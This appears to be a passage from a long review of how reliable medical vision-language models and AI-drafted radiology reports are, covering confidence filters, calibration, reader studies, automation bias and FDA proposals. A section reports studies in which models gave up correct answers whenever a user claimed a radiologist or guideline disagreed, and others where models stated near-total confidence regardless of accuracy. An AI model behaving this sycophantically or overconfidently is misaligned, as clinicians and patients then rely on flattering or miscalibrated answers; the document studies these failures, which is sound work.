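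At the strict threshold, the filter withheld 262 of GPT-4o's 341 wrong answers, along with 110 of its 365 correct ones. It caught only about half of GPT-4.1's wrong answers, because that model's answers varied less. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold separately for each model.

Much of the improvement came from skipping the hardest type of question. On VQA-Med, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 79.0%, but it answered 114 of the 125 questions about the type of scan and only 11 of the 125 about abnormalities. That change in the mix of questions would have raised accuracy to about 73% even with no improvement within any category. A filter should decline hard questions, but the abnormality questions are the ones a doctor most needs answered.

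### Why a consistent mistake passes

Entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers agree, so it misses consistent errors. If a model mistakes an effusion for pneumonia all 15 times, the entropy is 0 and the answer passes. In one published example, GPT-4o wrongly called an image a "noncontrast MRI" with an entropy of 0. The problem was worst on abnormality questions, where 28 of the 31 GPT-4.1 answers that passed the strict threshold were wrong.

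Some common causes of hallucination produce the same error at every attempt. A model that relies on the wording of a question, or on what reports usually say, is influenced the same way each time. The copy of LLaVA-Med that answered "Yes" to every question in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues would have had an entropy of 0, which indicates complete consistency.

The formula also gives low entropy to inconsistent answers on yes/no questions. If a model answers "Yes" nine times and "No" six times, the entropy is 0.29, so the answer passes even the strict threshold.

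Wienholt and colleagues report that checking an answer costs about $0.72 and takes about six seconds per question. They tested short answers about single images, but a draft report contains many statements that would each need checking.

### Checking answers against medical knowledge

Another approach compares the output with an outside source. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up relevant medical information and gives it to the model along with the question. *HalluciGuard-eye* (Wu, Ai and Wu, 2026) combines this with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, to diagnose diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The graph contains 47,832 entries, such as lesions, diseases and treatments, and 156,294 links between them.

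The system writes five candidate answers and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\log P(\text{answer}) + 0.3 \, s_{\text{image}} + 0.4 \, s_{\text{graph}}$$

The two scores measure how well the answer matches the image and the graph. If both run from 0 to 1, they can add at most 0.7, so this step can't rank an answer above another that the model gives more than twice the probability. The retrieved facts also influence each answer as the model generates it, which may matter more.

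On EyePACS, a public collection of retinal photographs, 22.2% of the system's responses contained a hallucination, compared with 38.4% for LLaVA-Med and 25.6% for MedRAG, another system that uses a knowledge graph. The 42.2% reduction the paper highlights is relative to LLaVA-Med. Without its knowledge graph, the system's rate was 29.8%.

These rates favor the new system because it chooses its answers using the same kinds of score that the team used to count hallucinations. The team counted a claim as a hallucination only if it scored poorly against both the image and the graph. The graph can confirm that diabetes causes bleeding in the retina, but not that a particular patient's retina is bleeding, so a false claim about a patient could go uncounted if it scored well against the graph.

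The results that depend on clinicians' judgments are more convincing. Five ophthalmologists rated the system's accuracy at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 for MedRAG. In a group of 512 patients, 8.5% of its responses contained a serious hallucination, compared with 14.4% for MedRAG. The team's definition of a serious hallucination included missing a disease that threatens sight. The team didn't fine-tune the rival systems on its datasets, so specialized training may explain part of the gap.

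### Using a second model as a reviewer

A second model could check a report against the scan. Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR* (unrelated to the report generator of the same name), built a test of this from 50 abdominal CT examinations at a Seattle emergency department. Trainee radiologists had written preliminary reports, and senior radiologists had revised them. The model receives the scan, the trainee's report and one proposed edit, and must decide whether the scan supports the edit.

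Nearly all the real edits were correct, so the team had GPT-5.2 write plausible but wrong ones, which a radiologist checked. The test set has 153 real edits and 121 invented ones. For each model, the table shows the setting with the highest overall accuracy. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy on real edits and on all edits.

| Reviewer | Real edits judged correctly | Invented edits rejected |
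|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.7% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.0% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 50.3% | 79% |
| Always agreeing | 86.3% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted most edits whether or not they were right. The other two models caught most of the invented edits but misjudged a third to a half of the real ones. Models also had trouble judging how much an edit mattered. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score for getting the verdict, severity and type of edit all right, at 33.9%.

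Reviewing a whole report would be harder, because here the proposed edit already points to the possible error. Newer models may do better, but the shared failures in ClinEdge suggest that a reviewer may fail on the same cases as the model that wrote the draft.

### Degraded images and typing errors

Poor inputs can also make answers unreliable, and software could flag these inputs before the model answers. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive and Calibrate*, added realistic defects to medical images and questions, mostly from SLAKE. The table shows two of the eleven defect types: streaks in CT images, like those from scans with fewer X-ray views, and random typing errors in questions. The scores are accuracy for closed questions and word overlap with the reference answer for open ones.

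| Model | Closed, clean | Closed, streaks | Closed, typos | Open, clean | Open, streaks | Open, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.6 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 49.2 | 42.8 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 70.7 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 34.8 | 29.1 | 28.8 |
| InternVL-3 (9B) | 75.7 | 64.3 | 59.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 73.9 | 60.7 | 66.8 | 45.0 | 31.9 | 39.4 |
| Lingshu (7B) | 78.6 | 77.1 | 69.3 | 75.1 | 59.8 | 63.4 |

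Typing errors lowered InternVL-3's score on closed questions by more than 16 points, although the image was unchanged. Streaks barely affected Lingshu's answers to closed questions, possibly because it was trained on SLAKE, but its score on open questions still fell by 15 points.

Xu and colleagues also found that the vision encoders' internal vectors contain enough information to identify the type of defect in an image. Software could use these vectors to ask for a better image. This would be safer than relying on the model to decline, since MedGemma often kept answering when Hao and Floresca blurred the images.

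### Can a model's stated confidence be trusted?

The simplest check is to ask the model to rate its confidence in its answer. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil et al., 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points, when confidence was measured by how often 20 answers to the same question agreed. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, had an average confidence of 95.4% and an accuracy of 65.1%. Neither larger model size nor prompting for step-by-step reasoning reliably improved calibration.

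Other methods rely on the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. Hao and Floresca used them to show that MedGemma was often confidently wrong on clean images. They counted an answer as confident if the entropy of the probabilities was below 0.30, this time using natural logarithms. With two options, one must have a probability of at least about 91%.

Developers can correct confidence scores after training. Platt scaling fits a curve that converts a model's confidence into its observed accuracy on questions with known answers. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on open questions from 42 points to 4. But Platt scaling doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. If a model assigns 95% confidence to every answer and is right 65% of the time, the corrected score is 65% for every answer, which matches the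 model's accuracy but doesn't identify the wrong answers.

A method needs extra information to separate right answers from wrong ones. Byun and colleagues added a score for signs of hallucination, such as how an answer changes when software alters the image. This raised the AUROC by an average of 0.053. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

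A well-calibrated confidence score can fail at another hospital because its calibration depends on how common the disease is. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of brain MRI, reports a form of this problem for stated confidence. Suppose half of the scans in a test set show a tumor, and when a model reports a tumor with 90% confidence, it is right nine times out of ten. If only 10% of scans at a new hospital show a tumor, the same reports will be right only half the time, by Bayes' rule. A rule that sends low-confidence cases to a radiologist would miss all of these reports, because the model would still state 90% confidence.

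Reinforcement learning can make stated confidence almost useless. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained two models on SLAKE with GRPO, rewarding correct answers in the right format. Accuracy rose from 44% to 64% for Qwen3-VL-2B and from 48% to 68% for MedGemma 1.5. In the run they examined in detail, Qwen stated 100% confidence on 1,060 of the 1,061 test questions after training, and MedGemma did so on all 1,061. The table gives AUROC, with Qwen first and MedGemma second in each cell.

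| Source of the confidence score | SLAKE | Six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.70 / 0.59 |
| Statement after GRPO | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.50 |
| Statement after training that also rewarded calibration (RLCR) | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
| Internal states after GRPO (DualRead) | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.67 / 0.65 |

The first two rows aren't strictly comparable, because the team took the original models' confidence from their probabilities but used the number the trained models wrote. Still, if a model writes "100%" every time, its stated confidence can't help a doctor tell good answers from bad ones.

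RLCR subtracts a penalty from the reward equal to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer loses 1 point at 100% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. The trained models still used only the two extreme confidence values.

DualRead, the team's method, leaves the trained model unchanged and adds small networks that estimate from the model's internal states whether an answer is right. One test used cases where the team swapped the image and the model's answer should have changed but didn't. DualRead gave the answer higher confidence with the original image about three-quarters of the time, while the model's stated confidence did no better than chance.

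DualRead was much weaker on datasets other than SLAKE, the one the team had trained it on. For Qwen on VQA-RAD, its AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.77 for asking the question eight times and measuring how much the answers disagreed. Asking repeatedly is slower but needs no access to the model's internals.

### Giving in to the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's suggestion even when the suggestion is wrong. *To Agree or To Be Right?* (Aranya and Desai, 2026) took questions that six models had answered correctly and told each model that a senior radiologist, a panel of five radiologists or a professional guideline supported a different answer. The table shows how often the models kept their correct answers on VQA-RAD.

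| Model | Senior radiologist | Panel of five | Guideline | Average confidence beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| IDEFICS2 | 21.5% | 32.6% | 36.8% | 83% |
| LLaVA-Med | 22.4% | 4.2% | 15.1% | 79% |
| MedVLM-R1 | 3.8% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 60% |
| MedGemma | 0.2% | 8.0% | 0% | 94% |

MedGemma and Qwen3-VL had the highest confidence but almost always gave in to false suggestions. Both are small models, but one of the frontier models that Felizzi and colleagues tested also gave in to invented specialists nearly every time. Repeating the question wouldn't help when the prompt contains the false suggestion, because every answer would probably agree with it.

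The paper offers weak evidence for its main claim, that models that hallucinate less are more sycophantic. Its hallucination score measures the model's uncertainty when software blurs the image, and its sycophancy score gives more weight to answers the model was confident about. A confident model will therefore tend to score better on hallucination and worse on sycophancy, whatever its real behavior. The correlation across the six models also wasn't statistically significant.

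*EchoBench* (2025) reports sycophancy rates above 95% for some medical models, including LLaVA-Med, which did worse than the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5. But it attributes the poor results mainly to failure to follow instructions, so some answers may have been irrelevant rather than sycophantic. VIPER, a possible fix from *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025), filters non-evidence out of the prompt before the model answers.

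### Does preference tuning change any of this?

No published study appears to test calibration, abstention or sycophancy in the same medical VLM before and after preference tuning. Kim and colleagues compared DPO methods but measured only accuracy and errors. Xie and colleagues rewarded correct answers and didn't use preference pairs. Aranya and Desai suggest that training on human feedback makes models more sycophantic, but the models they compared also differ in many other ways.

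*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO makes language models overconfident because it trains them to rank responses rather than give each one a realistic probability. If the training data always prefer "left" for a particular X-ray, the loss keeps falling as the model approaches certainty, even if the image only weakly supports that answer. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a large rise in sycophancy during the DPO stage of OLMo 3, although the preference data contained little sign of it. Both results come from text-only models, so they don't establish whether the same effects would occur in a medical VLM, or how large they would be.

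Two experiments with images show that preference tuning can backfire, though neither measured calibration. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) used DPO to stop a small general-purpose model from citing MRI findings without evidence when it assessed cognitive decline. On patients from a different study, the model's F1 score rose from 0.153 to 0.459 with text alone but fell from 0.723 to 0.477 with the full set of inputs. In *To See or To Please* (2026), which isn't about medicine, the preference pairs favored answers based on the real image over answers based on a blank one. Accuracy barely changed, but the rate of "blind shortcuts", answers that don't rely on the image, rose from 45.8% to 99.7%.

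*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses preference pairs to teach general-purpose models when to refuse and when to answer. This training could help with the problem Ahmed and colleagues encountered, where a model trained to refuse unusable images also declined many valid ones.

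## What happens when radiologists work with model-written drafts?

When a radiologist checks every draft before signing it, the errors that reach patients are the ones the radiologist misses. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed the peer-reviewed studies of AI-written reports up to mid-May 2026. Of the 101 included studies, only five were prospective or took place in real clinical work, and none had a low risk of bias. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome they considered clinically important: expert acceptance, blinded preference, errors and workload. The results, whether favorable or not, are therefore a weak basis for conclusions.

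The reviewers couldn't average the results because no two studies measured the same outcome in a compatible way. One study counted every rating by every reader, another counted the cases in which at least half the raters preferred the AI report, and a third counted the words that radiologists changed. The tasks also differed. In 61 studies the model wrote a report from images, while in the other 40 it mostly worked from existing findings or text.

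The reviewers judged all 68 technical studies to have a high or serious risk of bias in how they handled failed drafts, since leaving out unusable drafts makes a system look better than it is. They used their own unvalidated scale for these studies, so the ratings are rough. Because they also excluded preprints, the review probably underrepresents the newest models.

### Would a radiologist sign the draft?

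In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 8.8 million chest X-rays and reports from 42 hospitals. Four radiologists rated reports for 2,145 other X-rays, counting a report as acceptable if they would have signed it without changes. The error rates in the table come from the summary table in the review by Huang, Zhu and Ni, whose text misprints one of the counts.

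| Reports from | Acceptable | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model | 70.5% | 11.3% | 18.5% |
| Radiologists | 73.3% | 9.7% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4V | 29.6% | – | – |

The raters would have changed more than a quarter of the reports that other radiologists wrote, so this is a strict test that probably reflects taste as well as accuracy. For every 1,000 ratings, the raters found about 16 more false positives and 7 more false negatives in the model's reports than in the radiologists'. Yet they ranked the model's report highest 60% of the time, so their preferences didn't closely follow the number of errors. GPT-4V is an old model, so its low score is weak evidence about current general-purpose systems.

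In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023) tested Flamingo-CXR, a Google model, on patients from India and from intensive care in the United States. Radiologists compared its reports with the originals without knowing which was which. At least half the raters judged the AI report equivalent or better in 77.7% of the Indian cases (233 of 300) and 56.1% of the American ones (170 of 303). Preferences varied widely among raters.

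A report can be preferred in such a comparison and still contain a dangerous mistake. According to the published version, *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation* (2025), both reports had a clinically significant error in 24.8% of the Indian cases, only the AI report had one in 22.8%, and only the human report had one in 14.0%. So 47.6% of the AI reports had such an error, compared with 38.8% of the human ones. In the 2023 version, the AI reports more often got the location wrong, while the human reports more often got the severity wrong, so each could in principle help correct the other.

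The team tested this by having radiologists edit the AI drafts. In the 2023 version, at least one of two raters judged the edited draft equivalent to or better than a report written without AI in 80% of the Indian cases and 66% of the American ones. This criterion is easy to meet, because two raters choosing independently at random would reach 75%. In the results published in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), raters preferred the unaided reports for the American patients but not for the Indian ones. The team suggests that differences in clinical practice explain some of the disagreement.

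### Drafts in live use

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues ran one of the few studies in real clinical work. From November 2023 to April 2024, some radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, could load an AI draft into their usual reporting software. The team had trained a small model, with about 211 million parameters, on the health system's own X-rays and reports. Its input included an earlier scan, the reason for the exam and the radiologist's name, which may have helped it match their style.

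The team compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote using the model's drafts to 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they first used the model. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Given the margin of error, the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the model showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation.

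Radiologists edited the drafts heavily, making 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for a typical chest X-ray and 63 for other X-rays. They still saved time on both, perhaps because editing a draft is quicker than dictating a full report.

Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as model-written drafts, and found no significant difference in accuracy or writing quality. Radiologists later issued corrections or additions to 17 of the assisted reports and 16 of the others. These results are reassuring, but corrections only reflect errors that someone noticed, and 400 reports per group are too few to rule out a modest increase in errors. If 5% of unaided reports had a serious error, the margin of error on the difference would be about three percentage points, so a rise to 7% could easily go undetected.

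The results could also have other explanations because the team did not assign drafts at random. Radiologists could choose when to use a draft, and they may have done so more often for easy X-rays. The team matched the two groups by radiologist and by chest or non-chest X-ray, but not by difficulty. Randomly assigning drafts case by case would address this problem.

The team also tested whether the drafts could be used to flag unexpected pneumothoraxes. As 97,651 studies came in, software searched their drafts and generated alerts, which doctors didn't see. It flagged 24 of the 33 cases that needed urgent attention, a sensitivity of 72.7% with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 85%. Of its 78 alerts, 56 were for real pneumothoraxes. The alerts were ready after a median of 24 seconds, whereas radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, an emergency department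 sent home a patient with a large pneumothorax and had to call the patient back six hours later. An alert might have prevented this, but the study can't show how doctors would have responded.

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second prospective study, at three hospitals in China. Two junior radiologists reported on each of 296 patients, one with a draft and one without, and a senior radiologist then finalized the report. With drafts, the average time fell from 147.6 to 120.6 seconds, and expert ratings of quality rose from 4.12 to 4.36 out of 5. The ratings also varied less, which suggests that the drafts mainly improved the weakest reports. Because different people wrote the two reports, some of the gap could come from differences in skill between the groups.

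### Where the saved time comes from

A radiologist can finish sooner by typing less or by examining the image less carefully, so a shorter reporting time could reflect either. Model-written drafts also don't always reduce editing. In one study covered by Huang, Zhu and Ni, a model drafted the impression (the summary at the end of a report) from written findings. Editing its drafts took 18.3 seconds, compared with 12.2 seconds for the radiologist baseline, and changed about twice as many words.

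In another experiment, five radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI drafts. Their reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, according to *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, which also notes that the corresponding author had an employment relationship with the model's developer. MedImaging's *Generative AI Model Significantly Reduces Chest X-Ray Reading Time* gives the range of results across the five:

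| | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54.2% to 80.7% | 71.1% to 80.8% |
| Specificity | 84.9% to 93.4% | 85.2% to 87.3% |

With drafts, the least sensitive radiologist gained at least 17 points in sensitivity. But the radiologist with the highest specificity lost at least six points in specificity, and so raised more false alarms. The radiologists' performance became more similar, as one would expect if they were all relying on the same drafts.

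Radiologists may also rely on drafts more as they use them. In a study of five radiologists and 756 chest X-rays, drafts cut reading time by about a quarter, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* adds that the radiologists accepted more drafts without edits over time. The researchers suggest this was due to growing confidence. That confidence could come from learning when the drafts are right, or from checking them less.

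Studies of detection software, which marks suspicious findings but writes no report, provide indirect evidence of how drafts might affect radiologists. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* covers 11 radiologists who read 18,680 chest X-rays. Seeing the software's results cut their average reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when it found nothing, but made no difference when it found something. Reading a normal X-ray faster is sensible if the software is right, but radiologists would also read faster when it had missed a finding.

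Eye tracking can measure this more directly. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), eight readers reported on the same 35 chest X-rays in three ways: in free text, with an empty template, and with a template that AI had already filled in. Four of the readers were novices, either medical students or new residents. Accuracy is agreement with a panel of six experts, where 1 is perfect.

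| | Free text | Empty template | AI-filled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
| Time looking at the X-ray, novices | 28.4 s | 16.5 s | 8.8 s |
| Time looking at the X-ray, experienced residents | 8.1 s | 6.1 s | 6.5 s |
| Accuracy, novices | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy, experienced residents | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Most of the time saved came from the template rather than the AI. With the AI's suggestions, novices spent about half as long looking at the X-ray as they did with the empty template, although the difference wasn't statistically significant in this small study. Experienced residents' viewing time hardly changed.

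The novices looked less and still became more accurate, because the AI was better than they were. On its own it scored 0.81, higher than any group of readers did with its help. When suggestions are that good, checking them less does little harm on average, but it makes the reader more likely to accept a wrong one. The readers also paid less attention to the tops of the lungs when they used either template, and neither template had a field for pneumothorax, which often shows there. All the readers used the three methods in the same order, so practice may explain some of the gains. The AI was an image classifier, not a vision-language model.

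### When the suggestion is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to favor a suggestion from an automated system, according to a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) press release about a well-known experiment. In that experiment, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with AI ratings of how suspicious each one was, and deliberately made 12 of 40 ratings wrong. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the AI was wrong.

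People may be nearly as vulnerable to bad advice from a colleague as from an AI. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made readers less accurate regardless of the label.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with commercial detection software. The set included 14 cancers that the software missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

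The readers were much better at rejecting false alarms. On 14 healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with the software, compared with 21% without it. If drafts work the same way, radiologists will catch an invented finding more often than a missing one. Training a model to report fewer findings would then replace invented findings with omissions, which radiologists are less likely to catch.

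Eye tracking showed that the readers made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the eye) on the missed cancers, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributes the undetected cancers to reduced search effort. But a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain such a large loss of sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. The test also contained far more software errors than would occur in a screening clinic, so it can't show how many cancers readers would miss in practice.

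Explanations might reduce automation bias. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes another experiment, in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports that the six radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of these cases, and in about 17% when the software also displayed a heatmap of the areas behind its rating. The heatmaps always came in the last of three sessions with the same mammograms, so familiarity may have contributed to the drop.

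Only one of these planted-error experiments used full draft reports. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write drafts from the original reports of 20 chest CT scans and insert one to three errors into half of the drafts. Three readers edited either a draft or a standard normal template. Drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 without.

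The team interprets this as a sign that drafts save time without reducing accuracy, but the study is too small to confirm this. With about 30 reports in each group, the results are compatible with anything from 0.45 fewer errors per report to 0.23 more. The drafts without planted errors were also based on the original radiologists' findings, so they were probably better than a real model's. Four of the seven authors work for a company that develops radiology AI.

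Radiologists can also trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. In the eye-tracking study by Khoobi and colleagues, six of the eight readers reported little trust in the AI, and some of their edits must have replaced correct suggestions with wrong ones. Radiologists have to judge which suggestions to trust, and a fluent draft gives them few clues.

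### Does preference tuning make the final report safer?

No published study appears to have given radiologists drafts from the same model with and without preference tuning. Bai and colleagues compared reporting with and without drafts from a model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the Astra team made the same comparison using a model trained with reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues had reviewers compare the outputs of models trained with SFT and DPO, but nobody edited those outputs into final reports. So we don't know whether the reduction in severe errors they found would still benefit patients after radiologists edited the drafts.

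A simple calculation shows why it might not. Let *q* be the share of findings that the draft omits, *w* the chance that the radiologist also misses a finding when the draft omits it, and *c* the chance that the radiologist wrongly removes a finding that the draft includes. The share of findings missing from the final report is

$$q\,w + (1 - q)\,c$$

The table uses invented numbers. In the last column, the better drafts have led the radiologist to check less carefully.

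| | Original model | Better model, same checking | Better model, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted from the draft (*q*) | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Then missed by the radiologist (*w*) | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Wrongly removed (*c*) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Missing from the final report | 18.75% | 16% | 20% |

The better model produces a worse final report if the radiologist relies on it too much. By the same formula, with *w* at 60% and *c* at 5%, drafts help a radiologist who would miss 20% of findings alone only if the drafts omit fewer than about 27% of findings. In the RadMatch audit, no chest X-ray model correctly reported more than 49% of the significant findings on MIMIC-CXR, although flaws in the reference reports may explain some of the shortfall.

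In a direct test, radiologists would edit drafts from the original and tuned versions of a model, and researchers would count the serious errors left in the final reports. If 8% of final reports contained a serious error with the original version and 6% with the tuned one, the study would need roughly 2,500 reports per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only drafts known to contain errors, about 350 per version would be enough to detect the difference if radiologists missed 40% of one version's errors and 30% of the other's. However, this would measure only how well radiologists catch errors, not how often each version makes them.

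## What do regulators ask for before these systems are used on patients?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not yet set requirements specific to software that drafts radiology reports from images, and it doesn't appear to have cleared any. One company's models draft reports for more than 37,000 exams a day, but only under a research protocol, and radiologists review and sign the reports. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that proposes testing generative AI somewhat as physicians are tested.

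### Why the usual tests fit badly

Most AI devices for radiology look for one named finding. The maker of a pneumothorax detector, for example, can test it on X-rays with and without a pneumothorax and report how often it is right. But a model that drafts reports can mention hundreds of findings, each with a side, a severity and a comparison with earlier scans.

Testing them all takes a lot of data. With 100 positive cases, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 90% is about six percentage points either way. If the finding appears in one scan in 1,000, the maker needs about 100,000 scans to collect those cases. Unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention were even rarer in the Northwestern study.

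In slides for a 2024 meeting of its advisers, the FDA also said that open-ended inputs and outputs make it hard to define what a device is for, and that the device's maker may have built it on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, that another company controls. In a summary from the same year, the FDA added that these products can give different outputs for the same input and often rely on models that change rapidly. A single test run therefore covers only one of the reports a model might write, and the result may no longer apply after the supplier updates the model.

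### What the FDA proposes

The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no requirements. The agency states on its page for the paper that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't communicate what evidence the agency will expect from makers. The agency also leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions for the public in the paper.

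The FDA discussion paper's risk framework has two axes. "Activity" is how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information to taking action without supervision. "Consequences" is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that works for device makers, describes some of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, although both are only information.

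A draft report would probably rank fairly low on activity, because a radiologist reviews it, and high on consequences, because a missed pneumothorax can be fatal. But the FDA proposes to judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking. A promise that a radiologist will review every draft arguably deserves similar skepticism, because experienced readers in the mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues detected far fewer cancers when the software had failed to mark them.

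The FDA calls its approach to testing generative devices a competency assessment. Nobody can test such a device on every possible input, just as medical boards don't test a physician on every possible case. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages: device benchmarking, which is large-scale testing outside the clinic, and clinical confirmation, which gathers evidence under real or realistic conditions. Both stages test the finished product as hospitals would use it, not the foundation model alone.

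Innolitics lists ten benchmarking elements, and the FDA would choose among them based on the device's purpose and risk. The tests in the second column are examples for a report-drafting model and do not come from the FDA.

| Element | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognizing emergencies | Does the draft mention a tension pneumothorax? |
| Staying within scope | Does the model decline an X-ray of the wrong body part? |
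| Calibration and uncertainty | Are its confident statements right more often than its tentative ones? |
| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Does the summary follow from the findings? |
| Gathering and analyzing information | Does the draft answer the question the doctor asked? |
| Measurement | Is the size of the nodule right? |
| Communication | Does the wording encourage radiologists to check the draft? |
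| Robustness | Do repeated runs produce the same findings? |
| Performance in subgroups | Is the model equally accurate for men and women? |
| Agentic behavior | If the software can send alerts, does it wait for approval? |

Visual grounding isn't a separate element, though "task fidelity" could include it. If it doesn't, that would be a serious gap for radiology, where a model can do well on a benchmark without using the images. The FDA warns that public benchmarks can leak into training data, become too easy or fail to represent real patients. A private benchmark would prevent leaks, but a model could still do well on it by learning which answers are common. Swapping the X-ray and checking whether the answer changes, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, would be a better test of whether the model uses the image.

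### From benchmarks to patients

For clinical confirmation, the FDA describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigor and exposure of patients:

- **Retrospective evaluation** runs the device on past cases.
- **Shadow deployment** runs it on current cases but hides the output from the people providing care. The Northwestern team did this with its pneumothorax alerts.
- **Standardized patient interactions** use trained actors, so they have little relevance to software that reads scans.
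- **Clinician adjudication** has clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
- **A prospective study** follows the device in use, sometimes in a randomized trial.

Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, notes that the FDA does not expect to need a prospective study in every case. For report drafting, omitting such a study could leave out the most important evidence. Retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment measure errors in the draft, but they can't show which errors a radiologist would catch, because nobody edits the draft. A maker would need a reader study or a prospective study to measure errors in the final report.

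Many outputs have no single correct wording, so the FDA suggests comparing them with the consensus of a clinician panel or with a median clinician. That seems sensible for radiology, where the radiologist's original report often leaves out visible findings. The expert judges would have to be independent of the device's maker and the foundation model's developer.

The same rule would apply if the judge were a language model, which implies that the FDA is open to using one. An independent language model could still be inaccurate, and language models tend to undercount omissions, so a maker that wants to use one should compare its judgments with those of radiologists on reports that miss several findings.

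### Monitoring after release

The most contentious idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterward. That monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift, meaning gradual changes in inputs or performance. Katten, another law firm, says monitoring may also have to cover the underlying foundation model.

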